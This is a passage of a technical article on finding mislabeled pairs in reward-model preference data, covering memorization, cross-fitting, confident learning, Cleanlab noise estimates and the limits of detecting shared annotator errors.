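### Large human margins

The human margin for each PRISM pair is the difference between the scores a person gave the two answers. As the human margin grew, the in-sample probability rose steadily, while the held-out probability barely changed except at the extremes. Memorization was therefore concentrated on pairs where people reported a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they would expect an ideal model to use general rules for the clear cases and memorize only the difficult ones.

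This pattern is also a problem for error detection. Someone who reverses the scoring scale on an easy comparison produces a wrong label with a large recorded margin. This error should be the easiest to find, but it belongs to the large-margin group, whose in-sample scores rise most during training. A detector that ranks pairs by in-sample score may therefore flag close calls before it.

For PRISM, though, part of the pattern may come from the researchers' choice of loss. Following the recipe for Meta's Llama 2, they subtracted the human margin, scaled in four steps from 0 to 1, from the model's margin in the loss. This trains the model to leave a larger gap between the scores when the preference is strong. At a model margin of zero, a human margin of 1 increases the size of the loss gradient from 0.50 to 0.73. COMMUNITY records no preference scores, so there the researchers used the ordinary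 log loss, which has no human margin term, and estimated human margins from cases in which several users had answered the same prompt. The human margin again predicted in-sample performance much better than held-out performance, which suggests that the special loss isn't the whole explanation.

### Exceptions to the usual preference

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models consistently scored some language models' answers higher than others', and this ranking largely matched the human users'. When the recorded choice went against the ranking, its held-out probability fell substantially, but its in-sample probability fell only moderately. So the reward models had learned a general preference for certain language models' style and then memorized many of the exceptions.

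This matters for missed errors because random slips end up mostly among such exceptions. In the earlier example, 180 of the 200 slips were among the 260 minority labels. A held-out model that has learned the usual preference will tend to flag these slips. Training on the pairs makes the model less likely to flag them. It also makes the model less likely to wrongly flag the labels of people who honestly preferred the less popular model's answer, because it fits those labels and the slips in the same way.

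The pairs with the largest gaps in PRISM often had a very short chosen answer, sometimes a single word. The reward models also had to memorize many pairs in which people preferred a refusal to an answer that complied with the request. A short answer or a refusal can be the better one, but the Fudan researchers' pair about studying for a test also has a short chosen answer and is probably mislabeled. Their ensemble gave that pair a strongly negative margin even after training on it, so memorization doesn't hide every error of this kind.

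In COMMUNITY, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found nothing in their English proficiency or topics to explain the result. These users' labels would look more suspicious under a held-out score than under an in-sample score, but neither score can show whether their choices were careless or just different.

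Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs. It memorized slightly more, and the same features predicted which pairs it memorized. Since they did not identify wrong labels in either dataset, their results don't show how many errors an in-sample detector misses. The results do suggest that it would miss errors more often in some kinds of pairs than others, so the errors it finds would be a poor sample of all the errors in the dataset.

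### A second pass through the data

This effect builds up over training. In the same study, the training loss dropped sharply each time the models began a new epoch, or pass through the data. In the first epoch, each pair's loss is recorded before the model has trained on that pair. By later epochs the model has already trained on it, so the drops reflect that earlier training. The researchers trained for three epochs to study memorization, although validation accuracy was highest after one. By the end, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. A reward model trained for a single epoch would probably show smaller gaps than those they measured.

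*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes high memorization in the company's reward models and a catastrophic collapse in performance during a second epoch on the same data, though it gives no figures for the collapse. In response, Cohere split the training into two stages with different data. The first stage was a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, which an ensemble of reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality examples and a much lower learning rate.

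Other researchers have trained for longer without a collapse. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for reward models, lists the 18 best of the many reward models its researchers trained. Eight of those were trained for two epochs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models favor long answers, trained some models for five epochs and reported no significant fall in evaluation accuracy. These projects used different data and settings, so there may be no single safe number of epochs.

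Stable validation accuracy, however, is only weak evidence that a reward model can still detect errors in its training data. Validation accuracy measures how well the model ranks pairs it never trained on, while an in-sample detector uses the model's scores for its own training pairs. A model can memorize thousands of wrong labels and still rank new pairs about as well as before. A second epoch might therefore not harm the model's main job, or might even help, while making the model worse at detecting errors.

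### Can early stopping keep the errors visible?

If models learn the general pattern before they memorize the exceptions, there should be a point in training when the wrong labels still have negative margins. The best-known evidence comes from image classification. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first, the network predicted the true category even for many mislabeled images, but it later memorized the wrong labels.

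They also proved that the same sequence can occur in a simple linear model with two classes. At the start, every example pushes the model about equally hard, so the correctly labeled majority determines the direction of learning. As the model fits the correct labels, their push weakens and that of the wrong labels grows. If 20% of the labels are wrong, they supply 20% of the total push when all margins are zero, and about 65% once the correct labels have margins of +2 and the wrong ones −2. From then on, much of the remaining training goes into fitting errors.

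Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and replaced some of the answers in the training data with random wrong ones. At the start of training, the networks learned the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. The researchers attribute this to using the whole training set for each update, which can give each wrong label a larger individual effect on the network when wrong labels are rare.

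They report a similar but less convincing result for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each epoch was a single update on all the data. With 5% of the labels corrupted, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after the first epoch and only 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that predicts the true digit 2.86% of the time predicts one of the nine other digits 97.14% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine digits, it will match about 10.8% of them by accident, so memorization isn't needed to explain the result. By the second epoch, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones, which is again close to the rate expected by accident.

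Accidental matches can't explain the arithmetic result in the same way, because that task had 113 possible answers. But arithmetic also differs from preference data in that the networks fitted all their training labels long before they learned to solve new problems, so no general rule could expose the wrong labels early in training. Liu and Lu also say that the effect weakens or disappears when each update uses a small batch of examples. Reward models usually train on small batches, such as the 32 pairs per step in the Fudan experiments. The image result is therefore probably the better guide to reward models, and stopping early should preserve some signs of wrong labels that longer training would remove.

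Early stopping has its own problems, though. An image usually has one clearly correct category, while the reward models trained on PRISM and COMMUNITY agreed with only 65% and 72% of unseen labels at their best. A model stopped at that point contradicts many labels simply because it is a weak predictor. Liu and colleagues note that methods that keep the examples with the lowest loss early in training tend to keep the easy ones. A reward model stopped early would similarly flag some correct labels on difficult pairs. Even a model stopped after one epoch has trained once on every pair it is scoring.

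The arithmetic study also has a more hopeful result: a network can fit wrong labels without losing the rule that would expose them. One transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, fitted all its wrong labels. Liu and Lu then removed all but the 20 strongest frequencies from its output layer. Afterwards the network matched only 36.8% of the wrong labels but still matched 98.1% of the correct ones. The original network would have detected no errors, while the filtered one would have flagged about 63% of them and few correct labels. The filter works because modular addition has a known periodic solution. A more general method, which selected individual neurons in simpler networks, was much worse at separating the rule from the errors. Human preferences have no known structure that would allow a similar filter.

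### Why averaging more models doesn't remove the push

Averaging several reward models does not remove the effect of memorization if the models differ only in their random seed or the order of their training pairs. Every model has still trained on the label it is used to check, which shifts its scores toward that label. Averaging cancels part of the models' random error, as in the Fudan ensemble, but it does not cancel this shift, because the shift has the same direction in every model.

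Averaging the margins of several models can even make a hidden error harder to find. Take the board-game pair with κ = 3, and suppose that its in-sample margin varies independently between models, following a normal distribution with a mean of +0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.75, the same standard deviation as for the Fudan researchers' test-study pair. A single model then has about a 41% chance of giving the pair a negative margin and flagging it by luck. The chance falls to about 24% for the average of ten models and about 1% for the average of a hundred. Averaging more models brings the result closer to the in-sample mean of +0.17, but flagging the error requires the held-out margin, which is −1.2.

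Agreement among the ten models doesn't rule out a wrong label either. If all ten have fitted it, their margins may be positive and close together, as they would be for a correct label that is easy to predict.

Verhoeven and colleagues averaged each pair's in-sample score over 20 models that had all trained on that pair. These models differed more than those in a seed ensemble, because each had trained on a different subset of users. The gap between in-sample and held-out scores remained after averaging, and it was visible only because five other models had never trained on the pair.

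## Does scoring each pair with a model that never saw it solve the problem?

In the example with κ = 3, the board-game pair had a margin of about +0.17 from a reward model trained on it and −1.2 from one trained only on the other pairs. The second margin requires training a new model without that pair, and doing this for every pair in HH-RLHF would take about 160,000 models. Cross-fitting needs only a few because it leaves out thousands of pairs at a time.

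### How cross-fitting works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the dataset into K parts of roughly equal size, keeping related pairs together.
2. For each part, train a reward model on the other K − 1 parts, starting from a fresh copy of the base model.
3. Use this model to calculate the margins of the pairs in the part it did not train on.
4. Rescale the margins so that those from different models are comparable.
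5. Repeat the process with new random splits, and average each pair's margins.

A larger K gives each model more training data but costs more. Each model trains on (K − 1)/K of the pairs, so K models together do K − 1 times as much training as a single model trained on everything. For the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, the numbers are:

| Parts | Pairs each model trains on | Cost relative to one full training run |
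|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80,400 | 1 |
| 4 | 120,600 | 3 |
| 5 | 128,640 | 4 |
| 10 | 144,720 | 9 |

Researchers have used from two to ten parts. Selective DPO, a method that leaves difficult pairs out of training, uses two. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, used four, and *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors* used five. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), which compares methods for finding wrong labels in text datasets, used ten. It found that models that predicted the labels better were usually better at finding errors too, at least when classifying whole texts or single words, which suggests that the amount of training data matters. Going from two parts to five raises each model's share of the data from 50% to 80%. Going from five to ten adds only another 10 percentage points and more than doubles the training compute, so five seems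 a reasonable default.

The fourth step is necessary because one model's margins may be twice as large as another's even if both rank the answers identically. A merged list would then put too many of the first model's pairs at the top. The simplest correction is to divide each model's margins by a single number, chosen to make the resulting probabilities fit the recorded choices in the held-out part as closely as possible. This uses the labels under examination, but the number is fitted to tens of thousands of pairs, so each label has almost no effect on it.

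*Annotation Error Detection* makes a similar correction, fitting it on the same held-out part that is checked for errors. In preliminary experiments, setting aside another part for the correction hurt detection more than the correction helped, because it left less training data. The benefit was modest in any case. For one of the better methods, the correction raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by at most 3 percentage points on text classification.

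Repeating the whole process with new splits and averaging each pair's held-out scores reduces random variation. This helps find the board-game error, whereas averaging over the seed ensemble made it harder to find. Suppose the pair's held-out margin varies between models with a mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.75. One model then has about a 95% chance of flagging the error, and the average of five independent models would almost certainly flag it. The real gain is smaller because models from different splits still share much of their training data. With the same training compute as one five-way split, a researcher could instead repeat a two-way split four times. Each pair would then have four held-out scores instead of one, but they would come from models trained on only half the data.

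### Which pairs have to stay together

Leaving a pair out of training isn't enough if the training data still contain a close copy of its error. Suppose a labeler ranks four answers to a prompt and puts the worst one first by mistake. The ranking produces six preference pairs, and the worst answer is wrongly marked as better in three of them. If we randomly assign each pair to one of five groups and score each group with a model trained on the other four, there is a 96% chance that the model scoring a given wrong pair has trained on at least one of the other two.

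A model that never saw a pair may still have memorized a high score for the worst answer from other pairs. Because a reward model scores each answer separately, that high score carries over to the held-out pair. If it adds 1.5 points to a margin that should have been −1.2, the margin becomes +0.3 and the wrong label goes undetected, as it could with an in-sample score. Keeping all six pairs in the same part of the data avoids this.

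Pairs from the same conversation can leak in a similar way, because earlier messages reappear in later prompts. Pairs from the same annotator can also leak, though less directly. Someone who misreads the rating scale may make the same error on dozens of pairs. If the annotators also write the prompts, as they did in PRISM, a model might recognize that person's topics or phrasing and learn to expect reversed labels. Splitting the data by user prevented this in the memorization study.

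Strict grouping isn't always possible. If two annotators judged the same prompt and one of them shares another prompt with a third, all three annotators' pairs must go in the same group. When several people judge each prompt, these links can join nearly the whole dataset into one group, so researchers have to decide which links to ignore. Shared answers and prompts are probably the most dangerous links to ignore, because a model can exploit them just by memorizing text, but it would have to recognize an annotator to exploit that person's habits.

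Grouping can also discard useful evidence. If five people judged the same pair and one made a mistake, the other four labels would help a model detect it, but a grouped split keeps all five out of the model's training data. Comparing the five labels directly is easier in that case.

Software may not keep related pairs together automatically. Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding wrong labels, has a built-in five-way split that balances the labels across the parts but can put related items in different parts. To use it properly on preference data, researchers have to split the data themselves, keeping related pairs in the same part, and give Cleanlab the probabilities from models trained on that split.

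### Do held-out scores find more errors?

No published experiment seems to compare in-sample and held-out detection on the same preference pairs with known errors. The memorization study calculated both kinds of score, but its researchers didn't know which labels were wrong. The closest evidence comes from *Annotation Error Detection*, which covers nine English text datasets, none of them about preferences. The researchers ran nine detection methods twice, first with ten-part cross-validation and then with a single model trained on all the data it was checking.

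Two of these methods resemble using a margin. Retag flags every label that differs from the model's prediction, which is like setting the cutoff at zero. Classification Uncertainty ranks labels by how low a probability the model assigns them, and the researchers counted the least probable 10% as flagged. The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when in-sample predictions replaced held-out ones. ATIS contains requests for flight information, and IMDb and SST contain film reviews.

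| Dataset | Retag: precision | Retag: recall | Classification Uncertainty: precision | Classification Uncertainty: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | +29 | −32 | −3 | −7 |
| IMDb | +78 | −64 | −12 | −62 |
| SST | +19 | −82 | −20 | −40 |

On IMDb, Retag's in-sample precision must have been at least 78%, since it rose by that many percentage points, and its recall can't have been more than 36%. The model had evidently fitted most of the wrong labels. It flagged very few labels, but most of those were wrong. This matches the formula for in-sample margins, in which training only removes flags.

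Classification Uncertainty flags the same number of labels in both conditions, so a cutoff in the wrong place can't explain its loss of recall. Its ranking of the labels must have become worse, as it would if the model memorized some examples much more than others. Lowering the cutoff would therefore not have fully repaired the in-sample detector.

The loss would probably be smaller for a reward model trained for one epoch, which memorizes less. Held-out detection may also be less precise on preference data than on film reviews. Given the accuracy of the reward models in the memorization study, a cutoff at zero would have flagged about a third of each dataset. Many of those labels must be honest choices that the model failed to predict.

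The researchers also recommend an alternative to cross-fitting called Datamap Confidence, which did well by tracking a single model's confidence in each label over several epochs. A reward model trained for one epoch gives this method little to track. However, the model's margin for each pair just before it trains on that pair is already a held-out score, and recording it takes almost no extra work. Pairs early in the training order get their scores from a model that has learned very little. Training a second model in the reverse order would give every pair one score from a model that had trained on at least half the data, although related pairs would still have to be next to each other and scored together.

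### How confident learning sets a cutoff

Held-out margins rank the pairs but don't determine how many to flag. Confident learning, which Cleanlab implements, sets a cutoff from the data and estimates what share of the labels is wrong. Northcutt and colleagues designed it for classification problems, such as deciding whether a picture shows a dog or a fox.

The method averages the held-out probability of "dog" over all the pictures labeled "dog" and uses that average as the threshold for dogs. It does the same for foxes. A picture counts as a confident dog if its probability of being a dog reaches the dog threshold. If a picture reaches more than one threshold, the method counts it under the most probable of those classes, and if it reaches none, the method doesn't count it.

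Confident learning then counts how often each recorded label occurs with each of these confident guesses. A picture labeled "fox" whose confident guess is "dog" is a likely error. Some pictures have no confident guess, so the method scales up the counts for each recorded label to match the total number of pictures with that label. It then estimates the noise rate as the share of likely errors in the scaled counts. By default, Cleanlab flags roughly that share of the labels, starting with those where another class scores higher than the recorded one by the widest margin. It drops any flag where the model's top choice is the recorded label.

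Separate thresholds for each class help when a model is overconfident about one of them. If the model gives everything a high dog probability, the dog threshold rises too, so overruling a "fox" label requires a higher dog probability.

A preference pair has no natural classes like "dog" and "fox". The obvious substitute is to list the two answers in some order and label each pair "first is better" or "second is better". Here are ten invented pairs, with the held-out probability that a reward model gives to the recorded choice. The last column shows what happens if we swap only the order of the answers in pair 10.

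| Pair | Probability of recorded choice | Position of chosen answer | Verdict on label | Verdict after swapping pair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | First | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.95 | First | Right | Right |
| 3 | 0.85 | Second | Right | Right |
| 4 | 0.80 | First | Right | Right |
| 5 | 0.75 | Second | Right | Right |
| 6 | 0.70 | Second | Right | Right |
| 7 | 0.60 | Second | Not counted | Right |
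| 8 | 0.40 | First | Not counted | Wrong |
| 9 | 0.30 | Second | Wrong | Not counted |
| 10 | 0.10 | First | Wrong | Wrong |

In the original order, the model gives the chosen answer an average probability of 0.64, both for the five pairs labeled "first" and for the five labeled "second". Pairs 9 and 10 count as likely errors because the model gives their unchosen answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90, both above 0.64. Pair 8 also has a negative margin, but its unchosen answer reaches only 0.60. Each label has three confident agreements and one confident disagreement, so the estimated noise rate is 25%. Dividing the two likely errors by all ten pairs gives 20%. Cleanlab's documentation warns that this simpler estimate can be too low when there are fewer than four classes.

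Swapping the order in which the file lists pair 10's two answers, and changing nothing else, moves the pair's label from "first" to "second". The threshold for "first" then rises to 0.775, and the threshold for "second" falls to 0.55. Pair 8 now counts as wrong and pair 9 doesn't, even though pair 9 has the more suspicious label. The estimated noise rate drops to 22%.

If the file always lists the chosen answer first, Cleanlab finds no errors. No pair has the label "second", and Cleanlab gives a class with no examples a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach.

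Including every pair in both orders solves this. Both thresholds are then exactly 0.64, the method flags pairs 9 and 10, and the estimate is 25%. In a large dataset with random ordering, the two thresholds would be almost equal anyway, so separate thresholds offer no advantage for preference pairs. Confident learning reduces to a stricter cutoff on the margin, about −0.58 instead of 0 in this example, and the ranking of the pairs stays the same.

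The estimated noise rate needs more caution than the ranking. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. For preference pairs, this would mean that annotators make mistakes as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. They also assume that each item has one true label, which leaves no room for honest disagreement. If 40% of careful annotators prefer the other answer, confident learning treats their choices as noise.

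A weak model can also raise the estimate. Suppose a model agrees with 61% of the labels and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.61. The threshold is the average probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.61 × 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.52. Every prediction passes this threshold, so the estimated noise rate is 39%. That is the share of labels the model fails to predict, whether because the labels are wrong, the choices are close or the model is poor.

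### The 2026 noise estimates

The Cleanlab estimates in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* cover five public datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Estimated noise | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% | Preference between two answers |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% | Preference between two answers |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% | Rating of one answer |
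| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% | Rating of one answer |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% | Severity of harm in one answer |

The researchers say they used Cleanlab but don't report whether the predictions were held out. Cleanlab's *Computing Out-of-Sample Predicted Probabilities with Cross-Validation* describes in-sample predictions as "overfitted and unsuitable for finding label issues". But the function that flags labels accepts any probabilities the user supplies, so using Cleanlab doesn't guarantee held-out scores.

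In-sample predictions would have made the estimates too low, so memorization could partly explain the three low figures but can't explain the two high ones. A model that had memorized SHP would be unlikely to disagree with nearly half of its labels.

A better explanation for the high HH-RLHF figure is that the researchers probably split each pair into a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer, then used Cleanlab to find which of these labels looked wrong. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) puts the dataset at about 161,000 training pairs, and Wu trained on 160,800, exactly half of the 321,600 items. The method in the 2026 paper also works on single answers, each with its own label, rather than on pairs.

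Splitting the pairs creates apparent errors, because whether an annotator chose an answer depends on the other answer in the pair. Suppose no labels are wrong, the two answers to each prompt are independent draws, and a classifier can rank each answer perfectly against the other possible answers to the same prompt. An answer better than 70% of the alternatives still loses 30% of its comparisons, and is then labeled "rejected" even though the classifier correctly rates it as good. Averaged over answers of every quality, this classifier's predictions would contradict 25% of the labels. Both of confident learning's thresholds would be 2/3, and the estimated noise rate would be about 17%. A real classifier, which can only estimate how good each answer is, would produce a higher figure.

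Splitting the answers at random could make matters worse, because the two answers from a pair share a prompt and always have opposite labels. If the chosen answer is in the training data and the rejected one isn't, a classifier that has memorized "chosen" for this prompt may predict "chosen" for the rejected answer too. Leakage would then cause a correct label to be flagged as wrong, rather than hide a wrong one.

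The other datasets fit this explanation. In UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, the original labels describe each answer on its own, and all three estimates are below 7%. The estimates for both datasets that record choices between answers are above 38%. The datasets differ in other ways, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. The Fudan ensemble's in-sample figure for whole HH-RLHF pairs was about 25%. The 38.97% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how many HH-RLHF pairs have reversed labels. A fairer estimate would use whole pairs, listed in both orders and scored by grouped cross-fitting.

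*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also cites the low estimates to justify treating UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF as reliable ground truth. The researchers converted the ratings in these datasets to binary labels, flipped some of the training labels, and tested SelectiveRM, their method for learning from noisy data, against the original test labels. SelectiveRM discards the training items that fit worst with similar items, and the Cleanlab estimate determines how many. The estimate for HH-RLHF is 38.97%, so SelectiveRM would discard more than a third of that dataset.

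A low error estimate shows that a classifier can predict the labels, but they can still be wrong. If GPT-4, which supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, consistently overrates a certain style, a classifier can learn to do the same, and Cleanlab will find little to flag. The tests can still show how well SelectiveRM recovers the original labels after the researchers flip some of them, but not whether the original labels were right. Confident learning also assumes that error rates depend only on the class. The researchers criticize other methods for this assumption, because errors in preference data tend to cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts.

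### What the parts have in common

Cross-fitting removes a pair's influence on its own score, and grouped splits also remove the influence of closely related pairs. Any influence common to all the parts remains. For example, the models usually start from the same base model and so inherit the same weaknesses. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) warns of a related problem, that cleaning a benchmark with one model may favor similar models in later comparisons.

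A base model's earlier training can also prevent a pair from being truly held out. The main SelectiveRM experiments used a small network trained on top of a frozen reward model called FsfairX, which had already learned from preference data. If that data included the pairs being checked, cross-fitting only the small network would not produce true held-out scores.

Models trained on different parts of a dataset could also learn the same bias, such as the preference for longer answers that Wu found even with random labels. Averaging the models' scores would not remove a bias they share.

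The labels in every part also come from the same annotators, or at least from people following the same instructions. If a mistake is common enough to occur in every part, each model trains on many examples of it, no matter which part is left out.

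## Which errors stay hidden even from held-out scoring?

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 similar pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other, and the labels favor the longer answer in 800 of them. These labels could have arisen in two very different ways.

In world A, the longer answer is better in every pair, and 200 of the labels are slips. In world B, the shorter answer is better in every pair, but annotators mistake length for quality 80% of the time, so 800 of the labels are wrong.

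Both worlds produce the same file. A reward model that learns the 80–20 split gives a margin of about +1.39 to labels that favor the longer answer and −1.39 to the rest. Cross-fitting doesn't change this, because every part of the data has about the same split. A cutoff at zero therefore flags the same 200 labels in both worlds. In world A these are all of the errors, so precision and recall are both 100%. In world B they are the only correct labels, so both are zero, and reversing the flagged labels would leave the group with no correct labels.

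More data would only make the estimate of 80% more precise. A better algorithm wouldn't help either, because a method that uses only the pairs and their labels has the same input in both worlds and must give the same output. However, a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which may already associate certain kinds of answers with quality. Those associations could help identify the right world, but they are evidence from outside the labels and could be mistaken.

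### One equation with three unknowns

Real cases are usually less extreme. Let s be the share of pairs in a group in which the longer answer really is better. Let a be the error rate on those pairs, and b the error rate on the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The share of labels that favor the longer answer is then

q = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If a and b are equal, this is the earlier formula for random slips. If they can differ, a dataset with one label per pair is enough to determine q but not s, a or b. With q = 0.8, the share of wrong labels could be anything from 0% (s = 0.8, a = b = 0) to 100% (s = 0.2, a = b = 1).

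Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example in which 70% of labels favor one answer. That answer may always be right, with annotators erring 30% of the time. Or it may be right in only 70% of cases, with annotators erring in 10% of those cases and 23.3% of the rest. The overall error rate is 30% under the first explanation and 14% under the second. A detector that flags the 30% of labels in the minority has a precision of 100% under the first explanation and only about 23% under the second.

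This example proves that, in general, noisy labels alone don't determine the error rate when it can vary from pair to pair. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to reward models and cites two earlier papers for it. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) argues that the error rates are intractable because they can differ for every possible input. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem has too many unknowns unless researchers add constraints. The 70% example is more direct because it proves the result with just two explanations that produce identical labels.

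Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, calculated how much such labels can harm a classifier. Suppose the more common of two labels is wrong on a share r of the items. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the noisy labels will make extra errors on at least r/2 of the items, however much data it has. Guessing at random on the misleading items would get the same share wrong. They also show that ignoring the noise keeps the extra errors to about r, given enough data, so in the worst case more elaborate methods can do only a little better.

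### Which assumptions would settle it?

Researchers avoid this result by making assumptions about how errors arise. The table lists the main assumptions, what each would mean for human preferences, and whether it excludes world B.

| Assumption | Meaning for preference pairs | Excludes world B? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates don't depend on the pair | A polished falsehood fools annotators no more often than an obvious blunder | Only if the rate is also below one half |
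| Error rates are below one half on every pair | No kind of pair fools most annotators | Yes |
| Errors cluster on close pairs | Annotators rarely err when one answer is clearly better | Only for clear pairs |
| Similar pairs have similar error rates | Annotators are about equally reliable on similar questions | No |
| The chance that each label is right is known | Someone has measured the reliability of each label | Yes |
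| Each pair has three independent labels | Annotators don't copy or influence one another | No |

Confident learning assumes that error rates depend only on an item's true class. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) says this assumption is the most widely used, and *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes it as standard. But it is doubtful for human labels, because a 2021 study cited in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* found that people's labeling errors depend on the individual item.

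Requiring error rates below one half rules out world B, but it doesn't always ensure that the model learns the right ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that it does when each item's features determine the right answer. If similar-looking items can have different right answers, the errors must also be equally likely in both directions. In the earlier example, annotators sometimes marked the longer answer out of habit, so their errors were more likely in one direction, and the model learned the wrong ranking although no error rate exceeded 30%. If we know only that both error rates are below one half, the labels must favor one answer more than 75% of the time before we can be sure that it is usually the better one.

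Cheng and colleagues assume that similar items have similar error rates, but both worlds in the example satisfy this assumption, since the error rate is 20% for every pair in world A and 80% for every pair in world B. Their method also needs some trusted labels, which it selects using a classifier trained on the noisy labels. In world B, it would probably select the labels that favor the longer answer.

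Berthon and colleagues assume that each label comes with the probability that it is right, and suggest using a neural network's output as this probability. That works only if the network has learned from something better than the labels being checked. A network trained on those labels would give 0.8 to the labels for longer answers in either world.

Collecting more labels per pair solves part of the problem. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three independent labels per item are necessary and sufficient to recover the error rates, except that the two answers may be swapped. In their 70% example, three annotators would all agree on 37% of the items if the same answer were always right, and on 65% under the other explanation, so the extra labels can distinguish the two explanations. But they can't distinguish world A from world B, which differ only by the swap that the theorem leaves open. In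 both worlds, all three annotators would choose the longer answer 51% of the time.

The version of the theorem in *InstanT* (2023) also requires each label to be informative. For preference pairs, this means the chance of choosing the longer answer must depend on which answer is better. An annotator who chooses the longer answer 80% of the time regardless of quality fails this condition, and could have produced the labels in either world.

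Pan and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the error rates a and b add up to less than one. World B can satisfy this too, for example if annotators err on 80% of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better and would err on 10% of the others. So Pan and colleagues also rely on a small set of clean labels. Their method is for ratings of single answers rather than pairs.

### Flips tied to an irrelevant feature

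Shared errors can do harm even when they affect only a minority of a dataset. In simulations from October 2026, Luo and colleagues gave each comparison 10 or 50 numerical features and made the true margin a weighted sum of them. The weights define a direction in feature space that determines how the model ranks every pair. An estimated direction 0° from the true one ranks every pair correctly, while one 90° away would be little better than guessing.

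They then chose another direction, unrelated to the true preference, and concentrated the flips on comparisons that scored high along it. A comparison two standard deviations above the average was about 55 times as likely to be flipped as an average one, unless either probability was capped at 100%. So even when only 10% of labels were flipped, most labels on the highest-scoring comparisons were probably wrong.

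These flips harmed the estimated direction no more than random flips when the features followed a symmetric bell curve, but they pulled the estimate away from the true direction when the features were skewed. The table gives the average angle between the estimated and true directions for two methods. One is ordinary DPO, which amounts to logistic regression in this setting. The other is RW-DPO, the researchers' method, which reduces the influence of labels that conflict with the model's predictions.

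| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | RW-DPO | Fit to the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 13.9° | 8.8° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 21.5° | 8.8° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 35.8° | 8.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.6° | 8.8° |

RW-DPO removed about 28% of the extra error with 10% of labels flipped, 18% with 20% flipped, and 4% with 30% flipped. With 40% flipped, none of the tested methods, including RW-DPO, recovered the true direction. Averaged over the four flip rates, RW-DPO reduced the relative error of the weights from 0.666 to 0.526. This measure also counts errors in the overall size of the weights, which don't affect the ranking, so it can make the improvement look larger.

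These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned every method on correct labels for a fifth of the comparisons, and someone cleaning a real dataset would not normally have such labels. Cross-fitting would not have helped much, because with at least 32 training comparisons per feature, the models had little capacity to memorize individual labels.

Luo and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which the flipped comparisons are exactly those that the true direction and some other direction rank differently. If the two directions are 60° apart and the features are symmetric, only a third of the labels are wrong, but almost all of the labels, right and wrong, fit the other direction. Ordinary training finds that direction, and RW-DPO stays near it if it starts there. Hardly any of the wrong labels would then have a negative margin.

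RW-DPO assumes that most labels are right and can't confirm this from the data. It gives each label a weight between 1, which keeps the label as given, and 0, which reverses it. Keeping every label and learning one ranking fits the data exactly as well as reversing every label and learning the opposite ranking. A penalty on low weights breaks the tie in favor of keeping the labels.

### Careful annotators who make the same mistake

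To show that annotators share an error, researchers must compare the annotators' judgments with more reliable ones. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made this comparison for factual mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked the errors in these texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error.

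The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. A model trained to predict the crowd workers' judgments would wrongly learn that cautious answers are less accurate.

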